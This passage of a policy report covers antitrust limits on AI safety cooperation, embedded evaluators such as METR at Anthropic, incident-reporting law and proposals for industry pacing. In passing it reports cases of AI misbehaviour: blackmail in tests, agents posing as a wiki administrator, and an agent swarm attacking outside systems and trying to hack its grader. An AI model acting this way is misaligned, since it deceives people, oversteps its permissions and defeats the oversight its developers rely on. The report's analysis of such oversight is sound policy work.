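| Official guidelines | Explain which kinds of safety cooperation the Justice Department and the FTC consider acceptable | Private parties can still sue, and a new administration can change its mind |
| Business review letter | Tell companies how the Justice Department may respond to one particular proposal | Companies have to prepare a detailed request for each arrangement |
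| Wider use of the 1993 law on joint research | Guarantee the rule of reason and let companies limit damages to the actual harm | Applies only to contracts, and excludes agreements that limit output |
| Safe harbour for sharing risk information | State that sharing for a defined safety purpose doesn't break antitrust law | Companies may stretch the definition |

Guidelines would be the quickest to introduce. The two agencies had a set from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew it because they thought it was out of date. The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, voted against the withdrawal, so Felstead thinks the agencies may be willing to write new guidelines.

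The safe harbour would follow the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, in which Congress exempted companies that exchange information about cyber threats and ways to defend against them. The Law Reform Institute drafted a similar rule for AI in May 2025. Under its proposal, companies could exchange information or assistance in order to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect.

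Felstead prefers this approach because companies may need to warn each other quickly about severe threats. Unlike guidelines, it would also stop private lawsuits over the sharing it covered.

But an exemption could help the largest developers stay ahead. The 2000 guidelines included "safety zones" for groups of companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, and for joint research that faced at least three independent competing efforts. Felstead accepts that these zones probably wouldn't help frontier developers. The officials who wrote them wanted to protect groups too small to harm competition much, whereas an AI exemption would mainly protect the companies with the most market power.

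The Forum's members describe distillation as a security risk, so they might argue that the term "frontier model risk" covers a cheaper competitor trained on their outputs. They could then coordinate against that competitor with much less fear of a lawsuit. The agencies could go to court, which would provide some protection, but only if they found out what the companies were doing.

Congress could make this kind of abuse harder by limiting the exemption to listed threats, excluding prices and release dates, and requiring members to offer the same warnings to any developer that can keep them secure. It could also require a confidential record of every exchange for the agencies to inspect. These conditions would reduce the large companies' advantage but not remove it, because a small developer would still have less to offer in return and fewer staff to act on a warning.

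The same concern applies to a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. The Straits Times (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, that OpenAI had confirmed the project. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They originally wanted federal oversight, but are going ahead without that oversight because a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

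Their model is FINRA, which US brokerage firms set up to regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the new body would have no equivalent supervisor. Shared standards for reporting incidents could be very useful, because companies now have little reason to describe their failures in the same way or in much detail. But the three companies would also write tests for their competitors, and they could choose ones they already pass.

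### Safety research that companies don't publish

Developers also keep some safety research to themselves. Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that much of its safety work was unpublished. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and making researchers convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Anthropic researchers have described a freer system in which teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

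Many of the reasons developers don't publish safety research are harmless. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and plenty of results are too small to justify the time. Some research shouldn't be public because it explains how to defeat a safeguard. It is more worrying when a company holds back a useful method to protect its sales or reputation.

Some safety methods also make products better. Training chatbots to follow human preferences did, and research into supervising very capable models could too, since customers will pay for a model that does long tasks correctly.

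Publishing a safety problem can also hurt the developer that reports it. Anthropic attracted hostile headlines in 2025 after it reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests. A company that found the same behaviour and kept quiet would have avoided that publicity.

Customers are unlikely to push AI developers to share their safety methods. A business may pay more for a reliable model that doesn't delete its files, but it gains almost nothing if the supplier also gives its safety methods to competitors, even though this may do more to prevent a catastrophe. The chance to sell a safer product than its competitors can also give a developer a reason to keep its methods secret. Some makers of self-driving cars have similarly treated what they learn from crashes as a competitive advantage.

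When a company keeps a safety method secret, other companies and university groups may spend time on a problem that has already been solved. A competitor may also release a more capable model without a protection that already exists elsewhere. The company itself loses the chance to have outsiders check whether the method works as well as it seems to.

Private sharing through the Forum could reduce some of these drawbacks. Lawyers who would object to a company publishing a method might let it send the method to five competitors, which could start using it at once. If several companies contributed methods of similar value, none would fall behind. The March 2025 agreement mainly covers dangers rather than ways to make models safer, but members have exchanged improved safety procedures, which suggests that it could cover more.

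Outsiders still couldn't use or check a method that only members had seen, so members could agree to publish it after a fixed delay, as people who find security flaws do. Members don't have to share anything, so the methods that give their owner the biggest commercial advantage would be the hardest to obtain this way.

### Keeping a dangerous discovery secret

The weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 gave both companies a strong reason for secrecy. According to their joint statement, researchers came across the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics behind some current encryption, so an ordinary software update can't fix them. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't have these flaws.

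The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models, including internal ones, don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to move their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

The companies agreed on what to keep secret, but they didn't say they had shown each other the details. Much of the coordination seems to have gone through the US government, which the companies consulted about what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Google had also told the government about progress in this area, though to a lesser extent, and that the secret had held for months.

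Cooperation was easier because neither company had much to gain by abandoning it. Neither could sell an attack on encryption as a normal product, and a leak would have threatened their own systems as well as everyone else's. In the worked example, keeping quiet lowers the chance of catastrophe and hardly changes who wins.

Secrecy made the danger harder for the public to judge. On 30 November Anthropic had published a different attack, on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption, that would require an impossibly powerful quantum computer. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and breaks foreign codes, called for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even security experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was, and that the price of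 Bitcoin plunged. The joint statement was partly meant to calm people.

VandeHei also reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this research, and that it was unclear whether all of them complied. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed reports of such a request.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in 2012, supports careful disclosure of discoveries and close cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that new mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption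 products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in defence of their own research.

The discoveries support her argument, because if two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, others may well find them too. But her argument doesn't remove the risk that a spy will steal an attack once a company has worked it out. VandeHei reported that US intelligence officials feared China might do this.

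More research is therefore easier to justify for the new encryption standards than for the old ones. Everyone is about to depend on post-quantum encryption, so it is better to find any flaws now. The companies already know enough about the older methods to tell people to stop using them, and each further attack mostly adds to what a thief could take.

The secrecy also means that only a few American companies and one government know about flaws in encryption that people use all over the world. The NSA could use that knowledge to read other countries' messages. It has publicly called for a faster move to the new standards, which is some reassurance, since any system that moves is safe from these particular flaws. Other governments still can't examine the findings, so they have to rely on the word of the people keeping the findings secret when they decide how urgently to act.

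## Can outsiders gain access without becoming dependent?

An outside evaluator could examine what a company keeps secret and tell everyone else whether the company's account of it is fair. But the evaluator would need access to the company's unreleased models, internal records and staff, and the company could withdraw that access. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

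METR once explained, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. By August 2026, some of its staff were working inside Anthropic.

### Six terms that decide independence

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who chooses it, what it may see, who may redact its findings, whether it may publish them and who can dismiss it. One bad term can undermine the others. For example, a right to publish does little to protect independence if the company controls what the evaluator sees, and an evaluator that takes no money from the company still depends on it if the work requires access that the company controls.

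In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. The company said that releasing some safety information would help criminals or reveal commercial secrets, so evaluators would see evidence that the public can't and publish their conclusions.

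A Japanese news article, Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes the terms in detail. The contract itself doesn't appear to be public.

| Term | What is public about METR's position at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no money from Anthropic, which supplies equipment, desks and free use of its models |
| Who chooses | Anthropic |
| What it may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, the design of the models |
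| Who may redact | Anthropic, within categories set in advance; it also decides what falls into them |
| Whether it may publish | Yes, and Anthropic can't veto publication |
| Who can dismiss | No limit on Anthropic's power to end the arrangement appears to be public |

METR gets better terms than Anthropic's other evaluators. The company has three levels of access. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what the evaluator needs to see and must approve anything the evaluator publishes. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. If Anthropic redacts something, they can say whether they think the redaction was justified. METR is at the top level, with the same publication rights and much wider access. When SecureBio, which studies biological risks, reviewed part of an earlier risk report, it received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions,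 but Anthropic could veto or redact its review.

Accenture, a consulting firm, is a harder case. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their partnership over five years, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said that a pooled fund or a government should pay for the evaluation, but that neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic's fees, but the people running the partnership might still not want to upset such an important supplier.

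METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid depending on AI companies. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, which protects it from some of the pressure that other safety groups face when they expect such gifts. Its income includes money from the UK's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office, so it is less independent of governments than of companies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It has also tested the systems that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, so losing its arrangement with Anthropic wouldn't put METR out of business.

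Anthropic has a reasonable argument for some of the restrictions, since METR also works with Anthropic's competitors and information about how a model is built could leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The rule that the six embedded staff can't discuss their work with the rest of METR is meant to reduce this risk, but it also makes it harder for METR to notice if two developers are hiding the same problem.

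### What METR has published

METR's record so far doesn't look deferential. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk from its models was low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing.

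Anthropic used its power over the next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

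METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions and describe which conclusions depended on the redacted material. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader power than the one it announced in October. The work began in August, which may explain the difference.

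Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves. Anthropic's reason is serious, because the details of how one company sped up its research could help every other company do the same. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. METR saw the redacted material and could say whether it thought the redactions were justified, but that doesn't help readers who don't trust METR.

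Access did reveal something that outsiders could not have found. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence was defensible, but it left out the most important doubt, which was that the speedup might already exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

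Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks people are too eager to talk about verification. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to check (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She would rather see companies publish their evidence so that many researchers can argue about it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators also need the right expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

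### Are embedded evaluators like bank supervisors?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Amodei's comparison with supervisors placed inside banks because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

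Bank supervision offers evidence for both sides. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks that get less of supervisors' time because their districts have bigger banks. The closely watched banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. All three economists worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which is itself a supervisor, and they measured attention in general rather than the effect of having supervisors work inside a bank. Still, this is good evidence that close supervision can work.

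But supervisors can become too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its staff had missed the danger. Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up among colleagues. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed fired her in 2012 and denied her allegations, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on whether her account was true.

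These supervisors had legal authority, and the banks could not dismiss them. An evaluator who shares an office with the company's staff, and could lose that office, faces the same social pressure with less protection. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have examined. No such law covers AI evaluators, though METR has its own conflict-of-interest policy.

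Even frank criticism may achieve little. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Its supervisors had identified many of the weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them in time. METR can't order Anthropic to fix anything, so it must rely on publicity and the company's wish to keep its promises.

Banking also suggests that who chooses a supervisor may matter more than who pays it. National banks pay compulsory fees to their regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and can't withhold them after a harsh inspection. But in 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, changed its legal form and came under the more lenient Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished. A developer with several evaluators could similarly favour the most lenient, or dismiss one and point to the others as proof that it still welcomes scrutiny.

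A compulsory levy, with a public body assigning evaluators to companies, would deal with both problems. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. For now, companies choose whether to admit evaluators, although several have promised outside audits in a White House accord.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

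Having an evaluator inside one company doesn't by itself ensure that anyone else is warned. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which each party contributes and benefits, such as the Forum's system for exchanging jailbreaks, and it depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular kind of event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it, which the affected developer normally leads.

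A near miss might be well worth sharing even if it isn't serious enough to report. The Forum therefore warns against rules that automatically require a company to tell a regulator about any problem it shares with its peers, because companies would then share less. It also warns that very broad reporting rules would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and that a government may have nobody able to act on the reports it receives.

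The first warning is sensible, but it also suits the companies that fund the Forum. If sharing never led to reporting, five competitors could know about a grave flaw while the government knew nothing. A better rule would stop regulators from using a shared message against its sender but keep any separate duty to report the event itself. Companies could then speak freely to each other without avoiding the law.

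The Forum's members may use information they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. This rule is meant to protect the sender's competitive position, but it would be hard to enforce because engineers can't forget a useful idea when they return to product work.

### What government institutes could share abroad

Government institutes also have to decide what to pass on. They depend on companies for much of what they know, and their foreign counterparts depend on them. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed asking two questions about anything the UK and US institutes might send to the international network of such bodies: whether it contains a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

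If both answers are no, the institutes should share it by default. If either is clearly yes, they should usually withhold it from the network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide everything else case by case.

| Share by default | Judge case by case | Withhold from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute | Early results of safety research | Test results for unreleased models |
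| Standards for testing and managing risk | Risk estimates and forecasts | Access to unreleased models |
| Software for running tests | Detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | Reports of cyberattacks on developers |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after a model's release | Model weights and trade secrets |

Thurnherr was cautious mainly because the institutes might have no power to compel companies to share information. If the institutes pass on too much, a company may stop telling them things, and then they will have nothing to share. She expected this to change if governments gave the institutes stronger powers. She also worried that institutes that share everything could all use the same methods and miss the same problems.

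The proposal would help countries with no frontier developers build expertise, but it would leave them dependent. They would learn how to test a model, but not what the British or Americans had found in one that was about to go on sale worldwide. An institute could reduce this gap by sending a short warning without scores or methods, for instance that an upcoming model needs stronger protection against biological misuse. Thurnherr accepts that her categories are broad and that finer ones would allow more sharing.

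### Legal duties to report

California and the European Union now require developers to report some incidents whether or not they trust the recipient.

| | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
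| What developers must report | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | Serious incidents, such as deaths, grave harm to health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days for a first report |
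| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's fines are much more threatening to a large company. California's law covers one important kind of near miss. A model that deceives its developer can trigger the duty to report before anyone is hurt, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. California also protects employees who report serious dangers and lets members of the public report incidents. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027.

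Neither law guarantees that outsiders hear about a worrying event, because each covers only the kinds of event its drafters thought of. In 2026 AI agents made by OpenAI took over an old German-language wiki and used it to help each other with their tasks, sometimes posing as its administrator. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. Nobody was hurt, and the agents deceived the wiki's users but not, as far as is known, OpenAI, so the incident may fall outside both definitions.

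### A neutral intermediary

Aviation has a voluntary system for reporting near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier and told their airline, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has expertise in flying but no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. The FAA still pays for most of the scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

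A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a confidential report. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for more details. They then remove identifying information from the report and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing. They send alerts about urgent hazards and put the anonymised reports in a public database.

Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA later learns of a violation from another source, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was accidental and the person has a clean record for the past five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

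Some of this would transfer to AI quite easily. A body without enforcement powers could accept reports from engineers as well as companies, and regulators could promise not to use those reports as evidence. But removing names would protect much less than it does in aviation, where thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual failure might be enough to identify one of them.

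An AI report may also contain instructions for causing harm, such as a working jailbreak, so the intermediary couldn't put everything in a public database. Engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear losing their jobs or breaking a confidentiality agreement, so they need protection from their employers more than from a regulator.

Finding a neutral host would be difficult too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise but belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Developers might hesitate to admit problems to an agency whose parent department can restrict their models. A nonprofit could be the host if it had money from many sources and a legal right to keep reports confidential.

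### One warning, three recipients

Suppose a developer finds innocent-looking prompts that get past its model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The method will probably work on a rival's model too. The developer wants to warn the rival, a government institute, and a campaign group that trusts neither the companies nor the government.

They need different information. The rival needs the prompts to fix its own model. The institute needs to know how much harm the flaw could cause and which other models have it. The campaign group needs to know that the protection failed, for how long, and whether the developer has repaired it, but it doesn't need the prompts.

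The developer could use any of four routes. To compare them, it helps to ask how much a competitor gains, how easily the sender can cut a recipient off, how free recipients are to criticise, and whether anyone can tell if the sender has left something out.

| Route | Competitive gain | Power to cut off | Freedom to criticise | Ability to detect omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sharing | Some, since the rival learns how the safeguards work | High | Low for anyone who wants the next warning | Very low |
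| Intermediary | Small if it removes revealing details | Medium; the developer can stop reporting but can't exclude one critic | High | Low unless it can inspect records |
| Legal duty | Small if officials keep the report confidential | Low | High for officials; others may see nothing | Medium, with inspections and protected whistleblowers |
| Publication | Large if complete | None once it is out | High | Low; readers see only what the developer included |

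Direct sharing is the best way to reach the rival, because speed matters and the Forum already has a secure system for it. It is a poor way to reach the campaign group, because the developer would have to trust a hostile critic with a secret, and the group would worry that the developer would stop warning it if it made a harsh statement.

If the developer finds the flaw before anyone uses it, nobody has been harmed and no model has deceived its developer, so California and the EU might not require an incident report. The developer could still tell the institute voluntarily.

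Publishing the prompts straight away would be reckless. Once both companies had repaired their models, publishing a short notice without the prompts would give the campaign group most of what it needs. An intermediary could set the date so that neither company could delay the notice forever. Users of an open-weight model may never install the repair, so in that case the intermediary would have to leave out the technical details for much longer.

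The group would still have no way to know whether the notice was complete, and an embedded evaluator is most useful for checking this. Suppose the developer recorded 40 safeguard failures during the year and left two of the worst out of its public account. An evaluator who reads ten of the full records, chosen at random, has a 44% chance of seeing at least one of the two. Reading 20 raises that to 76%. If the developer picks the records, the chance may be zero even if the evaluator reads 20.

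So the evaluator needs the right to choose which records it reads, and the right to announce that the public account is incomplete even if it can't reveal what is missing. METR's power to disclose redactions comes close to the second right. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that its reviewers had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its February risk report, so readers can't assume that an evaluator has made this check. The campaign group would also have more reason to believe the evaluator if the group had helped choose it.

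## Can organisations that distrust each other agree to slow down?

If developers agreed to slow their research, someone would have to check that they had, because each has reason to suspect that the others are still racing. An evaluator who can choose which records to read could also do this. Dario Amodei uses "pacing" to mean limiting how fast AI abilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Between June and November 2026, AI companies, their staff and the US government made five public moves that could lead to pacing, but few of these moves committed anyone to slowing down.

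### Anthropic's offer in June

In June, Anthropic ended an essay on recursive self-improvement by writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. At the time, nobody could have checked whether the developers had stopped.

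An earlier appeal, made by the Future of Life Institute in 2023, set no such conditions and asked every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei objects to the 2023 idea because he thinks developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. In his view, models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

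Anthropic's offer is a conditional commitment, a promise to act if others verifiably do so too. Such promises can work between parties that distrust each other, because nobody has to slow down alone. Suppose each of two developers rates the possible outcomes like this (the numbers are invented):

| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows** | 80 | 40 |
| **It races** | 90 | 60 |

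Without any checks, each organisation does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 60. Now suppose each promises to slow down only while the other does, and can see at once if the other cheats. If one cheated, the other would start racing again, and the cheat would get 60 instead of 90, so both should slow down and get 80.

The checks don't have to be perfect. With these numbers, an organisation gains from cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. But recursive self-improvement could turn a short period of secret racing into a permanent lead. If racing alone were worth 150 instead of 90, the chance of getting caught would have to be at least 78% to deter cheating.

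A conditional promise can also fail because its condition is too hard to meet. If six developers each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing to slow down, a promise that requires all six has only a 26% chance of taking effect. Requiring more participants protects the company making the promise, but also makes it less likely that the company will ever have to slow down. A developer could sincerely make an offer like Anthropic's, get credit for it and continue at full speed. Anthropic's offer also says what it "expects" to do, which is weaker than a promise.

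### The July letter and Amodei's September plan

In July, more than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a way to slow development together. The letter couldn't bind their employers. But some employees know when a training run starts and how large it is, so they could notice a broken agreement before outsiders. They would need legal protection to report it. California protects employees who report serious dangers, but a broken agreement to slow down might not count as one.

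Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

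Only the first of Amodei's three steps, admitting embedded evaluators, committed Anthropic to anything immediately. The other two depend on other people, because they require developers in democratic countries to agree on limits and their governments to then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei also said that under pacing, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Companies wouldn't have to halt training.

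Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement between the major developers, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to speed up.

Two weeks later Altman went further, telling CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Outsiders could see that sacrifice, but they can't distinguish a model that OpenAI decided not to train from one it never planned to train. On the day Altman spoke, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside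 systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that report is right, evaluators also need to know which warnings a company's leaders have rejected.

### The White House accord

Also on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). Musk's signature was useful because xAI doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft and Amazon are members of the Forum but didn't sign.

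Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four things each company agreed to do:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
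- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results

None of this limits how fast a company can develop AI. That morning Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies were already doing some of what it sets out. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race would reduce the danger. Amodei called the accord "a start". Basu reports that David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

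The accord could still help with pacing later, because a company with an independent auditor could ask it to check whether the company is keeping to a limit on speed. The government's AI task force began work in October and told developers to report incidents. In December it agreed dates with the six companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and each company hires its own.

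### The speed limit

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a federal AI law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader pacing of frontier AI development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait of its own. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Neither step depends on what rivals do. They are the clearest slowdown that any of the five moves produced, and METR's staff inside Anthropic could in principle check both.

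These waits would probably have a modest effect. METR estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 8% in 14 days and by two-thirds in 90. A wait would prevent less growth than this, because people and older models can keep improving the next system in the meantime. Fourteen days is also short for an outside check. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took eleven weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

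Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, and some may have thought visible caution would be good for business. The delay is useful evidence that a company can slow down a little without shareholders punishing it, but it only weakly suggests that Anthropic would accept a slowdown that seriously hurt its business.

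*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI, like Anthropic, wants to pace frontier AI development. The two companies would still need to agree on how long to wait, which models the wait covers and who can punish a company that breaks the agreement.

Amodei's November essay also makes Anthropic's June offer harder to interpret. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and careful developers can build it safely. In June the company had said it would be good for the world to have the option to pause. Anthropic can hold both views if it wants the option only for an emergency, but a rival deciding whether to accept the June offer might reasonably ask whether Anthropic still means it.

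### Why a pause is legally riskier than a warning

Unlike a warning about a jailbreak, an agreed pause restricts what competitors can develop or release. Courts usually treat such agreements to limit output as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons.

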